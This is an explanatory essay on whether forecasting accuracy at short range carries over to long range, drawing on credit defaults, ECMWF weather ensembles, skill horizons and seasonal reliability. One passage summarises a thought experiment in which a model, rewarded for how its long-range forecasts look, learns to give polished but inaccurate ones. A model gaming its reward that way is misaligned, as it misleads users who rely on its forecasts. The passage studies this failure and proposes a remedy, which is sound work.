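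If a coalition or trade agreement has a 0.1% chance of ending each week, it has a 99.9% chance of surviving the next week and a 59% chance of surviving the next decade. A forecaster who gives it a 1% chance of ending in the coming week is off by less than a point. If the same forecaster raises that to only 5% for the decade, the error is 36 points. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up. In experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues, people's longer-term forecasts of a series of numbers were also more biased than their short-term ones. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) repeats these experiments with language models.

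How long it remains safe to predict no change depends on the subject. About 87% of companies rated AAA still had that rating a year later, and 50% still had it after five years. For companies rated CCC/C, the figures were 45% and 2.5%. A forecaster trained only on short questions may learn that change is rare without learning how much its rate varies between subjects, because those differences are hard to see over a week.

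The conditions behind a good short-range record may also not last. Interest rates, laws, alliances and the party in power often stay the same for weeks, so a forecaster can do well without understanding them. Over several years, they change. S&P Global Ratings found that 14% of CCC/C companies defaulted in 2022 and 31% in 2023, as interest rates rose and financing tightened. A forecaster who kept using probabilities calibrated to the 2022 defaults would have been far too optimistic in 2023. In other years since 1981, the default rate has been as low as zero and as high as 49%.

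More questions from the same period don't add evidence about other economic and political conditions. The AlphaBet training set, for example, has thousands of forecasts from only seven months. They may amount to thousands of observations about daily news but only one about the conditions of that period. A confidence interval that treats the questions as independent will be much too narrow for a forecast about 2031.

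In *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict a system one step ahead and feed each prediction back in to reach the next step. They proved that models fitted to long horizons also do well at short ones, but that models fitted to short horizons do worse at long ones. A long prediction is a chain of short ones, so it can't be accurate unless they are. But an error that is harmless over one step can grow over many. In chaotic systems, where small differences grow exponentially, the relative loss of accuracy from training at the wrong horizon also grows exponentially with the gap between the training and forecast horizons.

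Training on the longest possible horizon doesn't solve the problem either, because good settings become much harder for the training procedure to find. The researchers tested neural networks on four simulated systems and on three datasets: sea temperatures, Amazon's share price and simulated weather. On all three datasets, the best training horizon was longer than one step but differed from the test horizon.

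These proofs apply to deterministic systems whose long-run behavior stays the same, with data that cover all their possible states. World politics is not such a system, and language models don't usually forecast five years ahead by chaining together weekly predictions. An exception in the study may be more instructive than its general result. When the researchers gave a model the correct equations and left only the numbers in them unknown, the best fit at a short horizon was also the best fit at a long one. Short-range success is better evidence about the long range when it comes from a correct understanding of the mechanism than when it comes from a rule of thumb that happens to work for a few weeks.

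### A forecaster may have no reason to try

The explanations so far concern a forecaster trying to get the answer right. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Arun considers a model that could make good long-range forecasts but has learned to do something else.

Arun imagines a model called Requiem in 2032. Its forecasts over one or two weeks are extremely well calibrated, and its one-month forecasts are better than those of the best humans. In August, users ask it about an election in November. Its argument is more polished than its usual dry, hedged reasoning, and events soon diverge from it. Requiem even gets wrong the kind of intermediate questions it normally gets right.

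The imaginary developers caused the fault by rewarding every answer soon after Requiem gave it, which meant they could use real outcomes only for forecasts that resolved within about a month. For longer forecasts they used a reward model, a program that scores how good an answer looks. Requiem therefore learned to make accurate short-range forecasts, but at longer range it learned to give answers that looked impressive. As a remedy, Arun proposes recursive forecasting, in which the model predicts its own next forecast and only the last forecast in the chain is scored against the outcome.

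This is a thought experiment, and Arun does not offer evidence that any current model behaves this way. It also depends on developers having graded distant forecasts by how they look. Outcome-based training doesn't do this, since it rewards only forecasts on questions that have resolved. But developers also train language models on human or automated judgements of their answers, and some of those answers are presumably about the distant future. A model could pick up the habit from that training and keep it even after good training on short-range questions. It wouldn't need to plan to deceive, since training reinforces whatever style of answer was rewarded.

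### The case for transfer

Most of these arguments assume that the forecaster extends a short-range number or habit to a long range, which a good forecaster may not do. To estimate a CCC/C company's chance of defaulting within five years, for example, a sensible person looks up the five-year default rate, which is 47%, instead of compounding a shorter-range rate. This avoids the compounding error and accounts for hidden differences, because the five-year rate already includes their effects. Language models are trained on a great deal of historical text, including tables like S&P's, so a model can have learned a lot about five-year outcomes even if its forecasting training covered only a few months.

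Outcome-based training may also teach quite general abilities. To be calibrated on elections, prices and wars at once, a forecaster needs to judge how much it knows and how far to depart from the base rate on weak evidence. Those abilities should be useful at any horizon. A forecaster that has them would recognize that this week's news is weak evidence about 2031 and move towards the base rate, so its forecasts might stay calibrated even though they would be less skilful.

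Some evidence suggests that the gains from training are not tied to one set of questions. The model that Turtel and colleagues trained on machine-written questions also improved on human-written Metaculus questions, and it beat a model about seven times its size that lacked this training. Chandak and colleagues found that the calibration gains from forecasting training extended to popular benchmarks on other subjects. These results support the view that the models learned a general ability rather than just the quirks of their training questions. But they show transfer between sources or subjects, not from short horizons to long ones. A model could lower its confidence appropriately on a new subject without having learned how much further to lower it for a forecast five years ahead.

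The difficulty of a forecast also depends on what is being forecast, so a long horizon isn't always a hard one. Tetlock and colleagues compare slow-moving political variables to houses on a hillside. Engineers can't say when a house will slide, but they can estimate how quickly the risk rises with the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundation. Likewise, nobody could expect to name the US president 25 years ahead, but judging which countries are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons is less far-fetched.

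Suppose, for example, that a second forecaster can tell apart the two halves of the earlier group, in which half the cases have a hazard rate of 0 and half have 2% a month. At one month the forecasts are 0% and 2%, and the skill over the base rate is only 0.01, because almost nothing happens in either half. At five years the forecasts are 0% and 70%, and the skill is 0.54. The forecaster knows the same thing at both ranges, but over a month chance hides it. Short-range scores can therefore understate what a forecaster knows about slow variables, just as they can conceal errors in the hazard rate. The example assumes that the hazard rates stay constant for five years, which a sceptic would deny.

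### What should we expect to observe?

Tetlock and colleagues describe two schools of thought about long-range political forecasting, both of which expect accuracy to fall as the range lengthens. Skeptics expect forecasting to become hopeless quickly and see no link between expertise and long-range accuracy. Meliorists expect accuracy to decline at different rates for different subjects, and more slowly for experts who have a firmer grasp of the subject at short range. Falling accuracy alone would therefore not settle their disagreement, which is about whether knowledge that helps in the first few years still helps in the twenty-fifth.

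Calibration needs a separate test. If it transfers, forecasts should move closer to the base rate as the horizon lengthens, and events given a 70% forecast should still happen 70% of the time. The forecasters who are best calibrated at one month should also tend to be best calibrated at five years. If calibration doesn't transfer, forecasts will stay too extreme or settle around the wrong base rate, and the short-range ranking of forecasters will be a poor guide to the long-range one.

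The direction of the errors would help identify the cause. Forecasters who ignore hidden differences should predict too many events at long range, and those who rely too heavily on the status quo should predict too few. Changing causes should produce errors that many questions share, since a single recession or war can upset hundreds of forecasts at once. A forecaster affected by such changes might look far too optimistic in one decade and far too pessimistic in the next, so even a large set of five-year questions with the same starting date would be weak evidence about that forecaster's long-range calibration.

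Arun's argument implies that if a model has learned to be accurate only where outcomes affect its reward, its performance should drop abruptly just beyond the longest horizon in its training, even on subjects where nothing in the world changes abruptly at that point. A gradual decline would fit the other explanations better.

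## How does weather forecast skill fall with lead time?

Weather is well suited to measuring how skill falls with lead time, because forecasters predict it at many lead times and learn the outcomes every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) charts how far ahead the centre's forecasts of high-altitude pressure patterns met a fixed standard of accuracy in each month since 1981.

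### How an ensemble produces probabilities

A physical weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses equations for air movement, heat and moisture to calculate the next state, then the one after that. The estimate is never exact, so forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points, and the set of runs is called an ensemble. ECMWF's ensemble has 51 runs. One starts from the best estimate, and the other 50 start from altered versions of it and include random variations in the processes that the model represents only roughly. If 36 of the 51 runs produce a temperature above freezing in Oslo ten days from now, the ensemble gives that event a probability of 71%.

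The runs stay close together for the first few days and then spread apart. Haiden and colleagues explain that in a well-tuned ensemble, the spread should match the typical error of the ensemble's average. At long lead times, the runs differ from one another as much as the weather on that date differs from year to year, and the forecast matches climatology. It is still calibrated but has no skill, like the forecaster who gave every five-year question a 40% chance.

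A single run can't become less confident in this way, because it always describes one definite state of the weather. Once it has lost all information about the real atmosphere, it is like the weather on the same date in a random past year. If the temperature on that date has variance σ², the run's average squared error is 2σ², while always predicting the average temperature gives an error of σ². A single forecast therefore becomes worse than climatology while it still contains some information.

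The Brier score applies to events that either happen or don't. For quantities such as temperature, meteorologists use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats every possible temperature as a separate yes-or-no question:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − O(x)]² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be x or lower, and O(x) is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The squared difference is the Brier score for the threshold x, and the integral adds up the scores for all thresholds. The result is in degrees, and lower is better.

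Suppose three ensemble runs forecast temperatures of 10, 12 and 14 degrees, and the observed temperature is 12. For thresholds between 10 and 12, the forecast probability that the temperature is at or below the threshold is one third and the right answer is no, so the Brier score is 1/9. Between 12 and 14, the probability is two thirds and the right answer is yes, so the score is also 1/9. All other thresholds score zero, so the CRPS is 4 × 1/9, or 0.44 degrees. If the temperatures on that date in four past years were 6, 10, 14 and 18 degrees, a climatological forecast would score 1.5, and the ensemble's skill would be 1 − 0.44/1.5, or about 0.7. A single forecast of 14 degrees would score 2, the size of its error.

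### Why errors grow

Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded the modern study of chaos, proposed a simple equation for the growth of forecast errors in 1982. Let E be the error as a share of its maximum, which is the typical difference between two unrelated states of the weather. Then

dE/dt = aE(1 − E).

While the error is small, it grows exponentially at the rate a. As it approaches the maximum, the factor (1 − E) slows the growth to zero. This is the logistic curve, and its solution from a starting error E₀ is

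E(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − E₀)/E₀) e^(−at)].

*Scale-dependent estimates of the growth of forecast uncertainties* (2017) cites growth rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 per day for four weather centres' ensembles. At a growth rate of a = 0.4 per day, a small error doubles every 1.7 days. The table shows two forecasts, one starting with half the error of the other.

| Day | Error after a 1% start | Error after a 0.5% start |
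|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 7% | 4% |
| 10 | 36% | 22% |
| 15 | 80% | 67% |
| 20 | 97% | 94% |

The first forecast reaches half the maximum error after about 11.5 days. Halving the starting error, as in the second forecast, delays this by only about 1.7 days. Delaying it by a week would require a starting error about 16 times smaller. A large advantage at short range can also mean little at long range. In the table, the second forecast has about half the error of the first on day 5, but by day 20 the two are almost equally useless.

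Later versions of the equation also include a term for flaws in the model, which would cause errors even from a perfect start. In lecture slides on the limits of forecasting, Buizza, Leutbecher and Janousek fitted one of these versions to ECMWF's winter forecasts for the northern hemisphere. Over about twelve years, the starting error and the model-flaw term both fell by roughly half, while the growth rate rose from 0.33 to 0.37 per day. They expected further similar improvements to extend forecasts by only 0.6 to 1.4 days in a decade.

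In the logistic model, halving the starting error always adds 1.7 days to the forecast, so a small enough error could in principle allow a forecast of any length. Lorenz had already given a reason to doubt this in 1969. Errors in small features, such as individual storms, grow much faster than errors in large ones and spread to larger scales, so measuring ever smaller features adds less and less time. If successive improvements added one day, half a day, a quarter of a day and so on, an endless series of them would add only two days in total. For one version of his model, Lorenz put the limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted at 16.8 days.

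The 2017 study found this difference between scales in ECMWF's ensemble. Errors in features smaller than about 1,000 km had reached their maximum after two days. Useful skill, defined in the study as an error below 60% of the maximum, lasted two to three days at the 1,000 km scale and about seven days at the largest scales.

Some researchers now dispute the two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past data, until its forecasts for 2020 matched what had happened. The adjustments cut the ten-day error by 86%, and some skill remained after 30 days. But finding them required knowing the later weather, and nobody has shown how to find them in real time. Some of the gain also came from compensating for GraphCast's own flaws. When another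 model used the same starting conditions, its error fell by 21% at most. GraphCast's coarse grid also leaves out the small features on which Lorenz's argument depends. The experiment suggests that the limit for large-scale weather may be longer than two weeks.

### The forecast skill horizon

In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) studied how long forecasts beat climatology. They defined the horizon as the lead time at which an ensemble's average CRPS is no longer significantly better than climatology's at the 99% level.

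They used 107 ECMWF forecasts, which started every Monday and Thursday from July 2012 to July 2013. Each had 51 members and ran for 32 days. The climatological reference was 100 stretches of real weather from the same time of year in the previous 20 years. The researchers also corrected the model's average error at each place and lead time, which they estimated from 500 hindcasts for each starting date. A hindcast is a forecast made now for a past date, using only what was known then.

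For local values at a single moment, the horizon was roughly 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and region. It was longer for averages over larger areas and longer periods. The table gives horizons in days for temperature about 1.5 km above sea level. A ">" means the forecasts still had skill at the last lead time the data covered.

| What the forecast describes | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere | Tropics |
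|---|---|---|---|
| One moment, detail of 170 km | 23 | 16.5 | 22 |
| 2-day average, detail of 170 km | 25 | 18 | 26 |
| 8-day average, detail of 170 km | > 28 | 25 | > 28 |
| One moment, detail of 3,000 km | > 32 | 23 | 26.5 |
| 8-day average, detail of 3,000 km | > 28 | > 28 | > 28 |

Each extra day of averaging lengthened the horizon by about half a day. Part of this gain is artificial, since an eight-day average centred on day 20 includes the easier days 16 to 19. But Buizza and Leutbecher found that the averages were more predictable even after allowing for this. Averaging cancels out many of the small, fast, unpredictable changes and leaves the slower ones.

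In the tropics, correcting the model's average error extended the forecast horizon for eight-day average temperatures from 6.5 days to more than 28. Without the correction, the model's drift towards the wrong average temperature hid the information in its forecasts. Measuring that drift required hindcasts at the same long lead times.

Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015), in *Living with the butterfly effect*, say that skill close to the three-week horizon is very small and that few users may be able to exploit it. The range is much shorter if skill must be at least 25%. In 2024, ECMWF reported that its ensemble's skill for the same kind of temperature over Europe now took more than ten days to drop below that level.

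The horizon also depends on how many forecasts are tested, because a small advantage is hard to tell from luck in a small sample. For pressure patterns in the northern hemisphere, Buizza and Leutbecher found a horizon of about 22 days with all 107 forecasts, but only 18.5 days with 28 forecasts spread over the same year. A sample larger than 107 might have extended the horizon further.

### The second source of predictability

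A weather forecast for the next few days gets its skill from the current state of the atmosphere. Most of that skill is gone after two or three weeks, but ocean temperatures, sea ice and soil moisture still affect which kinds of weather are likely because they change more slowly, over weeks, months or longer. A warm patch of ocean can make a wet March more likely, for example, but it doesn't determine whether it will rain in a particular city on 14 March.

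Such an influence is much easier to see in an average than in a single day. Suppose that daily temperature varies randomly with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and that a warm ocean raises the expected temperature by 1 degree for a whole season. Any one day then has a 60% chance of being warmer than normal. If a 90-day season contains about 18 independent spells of weather, the random part of its average has a standard deviation of only 4/√18, or 0.94 degrees. With the same information about the ocean, a forecaster can therefore give the season an 86% chance of being warmer than normal.

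The best-known slow condition is El Niño, an occasional warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world. ECMWF's first seasonal forecasting system predicted the El Niño of 1997–98 six months ahead. Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe estimate that monthly average sea temperatures in parts of the tropical Pacific can be predicted up to a year ahead, compared with less than ten days for the most detailed weather forecasts.

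Greenhouse gases work in a similar way over decades. They raise the expected temperature, so a forecast of the average climate in 2050 depends on future emissions and how strongly the climate responds to them, and hardly at all on today's weather. Buizza and Leutbecher point out that this warming could also lengthen the measured skill horizon. If the reference is the climate of the past 20 years, a model that includes global warming can beat it at long lead times because it has a better base rate, even if it can't predict individual weather events.

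Meteorologists call the gap between the two sources the "predictability desert". *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) places it at weeks two to six, when the starting state has lost most of its influence and the slow conditions do not yet help much. Skill in this range is intermittent, and one source of it is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of storms that moves eastward around the tropics over several weeks. The slides by Buizza, Leutbecher and Janousek include a test of how well ECMWF predicted unusually warm weather in Europe 19 to 25 days ahead. The skill, based on the Brier score, was 0.03 when the oscillation was active at the start and −0.09 when it was not, a difference that pooling the two cases would hide.

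### How good are forecasts now?

Forecasters now also use machine-learned models, which are trained on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one, instead of calculating it from physical equations. ECMWF put an ensemble of this kind, AIFS-ENS, into operation in July 2025 and introduced a second version on 12 May 2026.

The learned models are better for most variables in the medium range, which extends to about 15 days. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports errors typically 5–15% lower than those of ECMWF's physical model. For rain and snow, the learned models are as accurate as the physical model is at a lead time half a day to a day shorter. For single forecasts of high-altitude weather, Haiden and colleagues found a gain of about a third of a day, while *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025)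 gives half a day to a day, from comparisons that included older versions of the physical model. By the logistic equation, a gain of one day is about equivalent to cutting the starting error by a third.

The advantage depends on what is being forecast. The learned models predict tropical cyclone tracks better but tend to underestimate the storms' strength. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts of wind speed ten metres above the ground and found that the uncorrected physical ensemble was substantially better at every lead time tested. Haiden and colleagues also found that the learned models' advantage tends to shrink over time unless developers retrain them on recent data.

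Models that forecast well at medium range may not do so in the following weeks. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that, on the ChaosBench benchmark, models developed for ordinary weather forecasting often did worse than climatology at lead times beyond about ten days.

Schloer and colleagues had more success adapting a medium-range learned model for longer forecasts. They made it advance in steps of one day instead of six hours, so errors had fewer chances to build up, and added data on the upper atmosphere. They trained it first to predict one day ahead and then to predict three days in a row. Training on longer sequences did not improve its scores. In tests on the years 2007 to 2011, which were not in the training data, it matched the physical model's skill over weeks two to six.

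This is encouraging evidence for transfer, since the model did well at lead times up to 14 times the longest in its training. But the researchers had redesigned it for longer forecasts, and they scored those forecasts only after removing the model's average error at each lead time. ECMWF's ordinary learned ensemble, which takes six-hour steps, developed strong biases beyond the medium range. Matching the physical model is also a modest standard in weeks when that model has little skill.

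In the AI Weather Quest, a public competition that ECMWF started in August 2025, teams submit forecasts each week for weeks three and four ahead, before anyone knows the outcome. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) gives the exact periods as days 19–25 and 26–32. Teams forecast temperature, air pressure and precipitation around the world by assigning probabilities to five ranges that are equally likely under climatology, from the lowest fifth of past values to the highest. The ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores at the four boundaries between the ranges, so it is a coarser version of the CRPS.

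In winter 2025–26, only 7 of the 18 teams eligible for an overall score beat climatology, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026). The best system that used AI to correct physical forecasts significantly outperformed ECMWF's physical model for all three variables in both weeks, while the best purely learned system did so only for precipitation. Schloer and colleagues entered a version of their model and analysed 29 weeks of its live forecasts. Its average score was slightly better than the physical model's but statistically comparable, and the physical model was better for temperature.

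The number of models that beat climatology rose during the competition's first year. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes much of the increase to new entrants, because the number of established models with positive skill stayed fairly stable. Some new entrants may also have beaten climatology by luck in particular weeks. Skill was particularly high during recent heatwaves and the current phase of the El Niño cycle, which is consistent with skill coming largely from slowly changing conditions.

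Physical models have also improved more slowly at longer lead times. Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's week-two forecasts outside the tropics are still improving, but that the trend for weeks three and four is only marginally significant.

### What carries over to social events?

How far ahead a forecast can have skill depends on what is being forecast. Forecasts of the average temperature of the tropical Pacific can have skill a month ahead, but forecasts of rain on a particular day do not. The same may hold for politics and economics. For example, the number of governments that fall in a decade may be easier to forecast far ahead than the date on which a particular government will fall. Some social conditions also change slowly. Everyone who will be 40 in twenty years' time has already been born, so the size of that age group is easier to forecast than the party they will vote for.

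But meteorologists, unlike forecasters of social events, know the main equations behind what they predict, and the same equations apply on day 1 and day 30. Checking tomorrow's forecast therefore tests some of the same physics that next month's forecast relies on. Nobody knows such equations for elections, wars or inventions, and nobody can run a trustworthy simulation of world politics 51 times from slightly different starting points to see how quickly the results diverge.

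Meteorologists also have many repeated cases. Buizza and Leutbecher could use 500 hindcasts to correct each forecast, and their 107 forecasts covered the whole globe. The period from 1988 to 2026 contains only seven complete, non-overlapping five-year periods, and forecasts for the same period tend to share their errors. With so few cases, forecasters can't measure their average error at five years as precisely as meteorologists can at 20 days. A small amount of real skill is also much harder to detect. If testing dozens of weather forecasts instead of a hundred can shorten the apparent horizon by several days, failing to find skill in a handful of five-year periods is weak evidence that there is none.

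## Does reliability at short range predict reliability at long range in weather and climate?

Weather forecasters call calibration "reliability", and they can check it for the same model at many lead times. A model whose probabilities are reliable for next week may be badly overconfident about the week after. But short-range errors can reveal something about long-range errors, because some of the model faults that cause them also affect much longer forecasts. Climate scientists have tried to use this link to correct projections for the end of the century.

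### How does a reliability diagram work?

A reliability diagram compares forecast probabilities with observed frequencies. Forecasters group past forecasts by probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot one point per group, with the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event happened on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are reliable, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from scatter due to chance.

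Seasonal forecasts often give the probability that a season will fall in the warmest, coldest, wettest or driest third of past seasons, so the base rate is one third. With only a few decades of forecasts to check, the individual points are unsteady. Researchers therefore fit a straight line to them, giving more weight to groups with more forecasts. The line passes through the point where both the forecast probability and the observed frequency are one third, so its slope is enough to describe it:

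observed frequency = 1/3 + slope × (forecast probability − 1/3).

| Slope | Observed frequency after an 80% forecast | Observed frequency after a 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 24% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| −0.2 | 24% | 38% |

A slope between 0 and 1 means the forecasts are overconfident. The event is more likely after a high forecast than after a low one, but the difference is smaller than the forecasts imply. With a slope of 0, the event is equally likely whatever the forecast, and with a negative slope, it is less likely after a high forecast.

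Forecasts beat the base rate only if the slope is above 0.5. This follows from Murphy's formula, in which skill is positive when discrimination exceeds calibration error. For a group of forecasts with probability f, a base rate b and a slope s,

discrimination = s²(f − b)² and calibration error = (1 − s)²(f − b)².

The two multipliers are equal at a slope of s = 0.5. At a slope of 0.4 they are 0.16 and 0.36, so a user would do better to ignore the forecasts and always say one third. Reading each "80%" as 52% and each "10%" as 24% would make the skill positive.

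### How reliable are seasonal forecasts?

A British government report had asked how good seasonal forecasts were on a scale of one to five. Weisheimer and Palmer (2013), in *On the Reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, answered by measuring the slopes for System 4, the seasonal forecasting system ECMWF introduced in 2011.

The study used hindcasts with 51 ensemble members, started on 1 May and 1 November of every year from 1981 to 2010. It examined forecasts of temperature and precipitation for June–August and December–February, two to four months ahead, in 21 regions that together cover most of the world's land. Each variable has 84 cases, because each region has two seasons and two events (a value in the lowest third and a value in the highest third).

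To see how uncertain each slope was, they redrew the hindcasts at random 1,000 times, refitted the line each time and took the middle 75% of the slopes as its range. They then sorted the cases into five categories:

| Category | Range of the slope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, perfect | Includes 1 and lies wholly above 0.5 | Warm December–February in the Sahel |
| 4, still very useful | Lies wholly above 0.5 but excludes 1 | Wet June–August in East Africa |
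| 3, marginally useful | Wholly positive but reaches below 0.5 | Dry December–February in West Africa |
| 2, not useful | Includes 0 | Dry June–August in southern Europe |
| 1, dangerously useless | Negative | Dry June–August in northern Europe |

For temperature, category 4 was the most common, and many cases reached category 5. Only one case, cold winters in northern Asia, fell into category 2, and none fell into category 1. Precipitation forecasts were less reliable. Category 3 was the most common, followed by category 5, but substantially more cases than for temperature fell into the bottom two categories.

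Reliability varied widely at a single lead time. Temperature forecasts for the tropics were almost all in the top two categories. In northern Europe, forecasts of cold summers were in category 5, while those of warm summers were only in category 3. A user who knew only that System 4 was reliable on average could have planned for a dry northern European summer using forecasts that gave dry summers a higher probability when they were less likely.

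Some of these labels are probably due to luck, since each case has only 30 years of data. If the true slope is zero, a 75% range will fall entirely below zero about one time in eight, which puts the case in category 1 by chance. The range will fall entirely above zero about as often, which makes a useless forecast look at least marginally useful. Weisheimer and Palmer warn that 30 years is a small sample for correcting future forecasts. The overall difference between temperature and precipitation is more trustworthy than the category of any one region.

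Other seasonal systems have similar problems. Weisheimer (2023) labelled the winter temperature forecasts of SEAS5, ECMWF's successor to System 4, overconfident in both Europe and the tropics. Langvatn (2024), in *Reliability of seasonal forecasts*, applied much the same slope method to SEAS5 and found that the reliability of its warm-summer forecasts still varied between regions. Forecasters often combine several models to reduce overconfidence (van Oldenborgh, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues, *Verification of regional model trends*), but this helps less when the models share the same faults.

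Machine learning has not removed the difficulty either. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2026) describes seasonal forecasts from GenCast, a model Google DeepMind built to forecast up to 15 days ahead. In one version, the points for unusually cold and unusually warm seasons on a plot of observed frequency against forecast probability lay close to a line with a slope of 0.5. On that line, events forecast at 80% happen about 57% of the time.

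### Reliable one week, unreliable the next

Palmer (2018) reports in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* that most medium-range ensemble forecasts are reliable, but that forecasts for longer periods become less so. In *A Simple Pedagogical Model Linking Initial-Value Reliability with Trustworthiness*, Palmer and Weisheimer (2018) examined ECMWF hindcasts of unusually dry weeks in Europe, from 80 starting dates between 1989 and 2008. The forecasts for days 4 to 11 had good reliability. For days 12 to 18 and the following two weeks, the line on the reliability diagram was flat, meaning that unusually dry weeks occurred about equally often whatever probability the model had given them.

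The model, the region and the event were the same throughout, so checking only the first period would have given no warning about the second. Palmer and Weisheimer think the cause is probably model error, which builds up relatively slowly, more than error in the starting conditions. *A personal perspective on modelling the climate system* likewise describes large-scale model errors as having a secondary effect on reliability a day or two ahead but a central one over a season.

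However, even a perfect ensemble can produce a flat line. Suppose that nothing about the third week is predictable and that each of the ensemble's 51 runs has a one-third chance of a dry week. By chance alone, the fraction of dry runs will vary between forecasts with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The week will be dry a third of the time whether the ensemble gives 27% or 40%, so the line will be flat. The fraction varies more in smaller ensembles. How harmful a flat line is also depends on how far the forecasts are from the base rate. Forecasts of 27% and 40% would mislead few people, but a flat line through forecasts of 5% and 80% would show serious overconfidence.

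ECMWF's early ensemble shows why adjusting a model at one lead time may not fix its forecasts at another. Palmer recalls that the ensemble's runs differed only in their starting conditions. Outside the tropics they were somewhat too close together by day 7, and in the tropics they were much too close together by day 3. Larger differences at the start could have produced the right spread on day 7, but would have made the spread too wide in the first few days. The developers instead added random variations to the processes in the model, so that uncertainty kept growing during the forecast.

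### Can seasonal errors correct climate projections?

Climate scientists project the weather of the late twenty-first century with models much like those that produce seasonal forecasts. Nobody can yet check a projection for 2080, but thousands of seasonal hindcasts, which are forecasts run for past seasons, can be compared with what happened. In *Toward seamless prediction* (2008), Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues proposed using the reliability of seasonal forecasts to correct climate projections. They demonstrated the method on the regional rainfall projections behind the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They measured reliability using DEMETER, a European collection of seasonal hindcasts from several models.

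Suppose that a model gives an 80% chance that a summer in the 2080s will be as dry as the driest third of summers today. If the slope of the seasonal forecasts for the same region and event is 0.4, the corrected chance is

1/3 + 0.4 × (0.80 − 1/3) = 0.52.

The corrected projection still implies that dry summers will become more common, but by 19 percentage points instead of 47. If the slope were 0, the correction would return the projection to 33%, because the model would have shown no ability to predict when dry summers are more likely.

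Clouds and rising columns of moist air form within hours, but they affect both next season's rainfall and the climate's response to greenhouse gases, so representing them badly in a model may make both forecasts worse. The correction uses reliability rather than skill, because a seasonal forecast that correctly stays near a probability of one third has little skill but shows no sign of a fault in the model.

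The same idea applies to attribution, which estimates how much climate change has altered the chance of a particular extreme event. *Atmospheric seasonal forecasts of the twentieth century* found the model's seasonal hindcasts reliable for very cold winters in southern Europe and took this as a reason to trust its attribution estimates for such winters. Where the hindcasts are unreliable, it recommends distrusting the estimates, which probably overstate the effect of climate change.

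### Are the two kinds of forecast related at all?

Some climate scientists objected to the 2008 proposal. According to Palmer and Weisheimer, Scaife and colleagues argued in 2009 that a seasonal forecast mostly concerns the climate's internal fluctuations, such as El Niño, while a projection concerns its response to an outside influence, greenhouse gases. A model could therefore be poor at one and good at the other. Stott and colleagues added in 2016 that a model can attribute an event correctly even if nobody could have predicted it a season ahead.

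Palmer and Weisheimer imagined a machine in which a ball drops onto a ridge between two channels and rolls into a cup on the left or the right. A fan represents greenhouse gases. The channels have a twist, which a model of the machine leaves out. With the fan off, the ball lands in each cup half the time in both the machine and the model, so the model's long-run statistics are perfect. But turning the fan on makes the ball land in the right-hand cup more often in the machine and less often in the model.

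The aim is to discover the fault while the fan is still off. Palmer and Weisheimer compare forecasts with outcomes for balls that start in six different places:

| Starting place | Model's chance of the left cup | Real frequency of the left cup |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 0% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| D | 100% | 50% |
| E | 0% | 100% |
| F | 100% | 0% |

If the six places are equally common, the ball lands in the left cup half the time whether the forecast was 0%, 50% or 100%. The reliability line is therefore flat, which shows that something is wrong even though the long-run frequencies are right. Starting place C also answers part of Stott's objection. The outcome there is unpredictable and the model correctly gives 50%, so reliability tests both whether a model can predict the outcome and whether its probabilities reflect the uncertainty when it can't.

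Palmer and Weisheimer's machine is proof that short-range forecasts can expose a fault that long-run averages hide. But they designed it so that one missing twist causes both errors. In a different machine, the model could have the right channels but a fan that blows from the wrong side. Every forecast made with the fan off would be reliable, but the predicted response to the fan would be backwards. This is why the proposal's supporters call seasonal reliability necessary but not sufficient for trusting a projection.

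A model may not even need to be reliable at seasonal range for its climate projections to be reliable. Seasonal forecasts also go wrong when the starting conditions, especially in the ocean, are poorly measured. A projection for 2080 hardly depends on those conditions, so a model could fail the seasonal test for a reason that has little bearing on its projections. Palmer argues that seasonal rainfall forecasts are unreliable because of errors in the models, not in the observations. If he is right, this objection is weaker for rainfall.

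### Testing the correction on a stand-in for the future

*Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability* (Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer, 2016) tested the proposal without waiting for the end of the century. The study used two versions of a Japanese atmospheric model, one with grid cells about 180 km across and one with cells about 20 km across. It treated the finer version as the truth and tested whether the correction would bring the coarser version's projections closer to it.

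Both versions simulated the climates of 1979–2003 and 2075–99. The researchers also used the coarse version to make retrospective seasonal forecasts for 1979–2003, with 21 members per forecast, and compared them with the fine version's weather. This gave them a reliability slope for wet and dry seasons in each of 21 land regions. They used the slopes to adjust the coarse version's probabilities of wet and dry seasons in 2075–99, then measured how far the results were from the fine version's.

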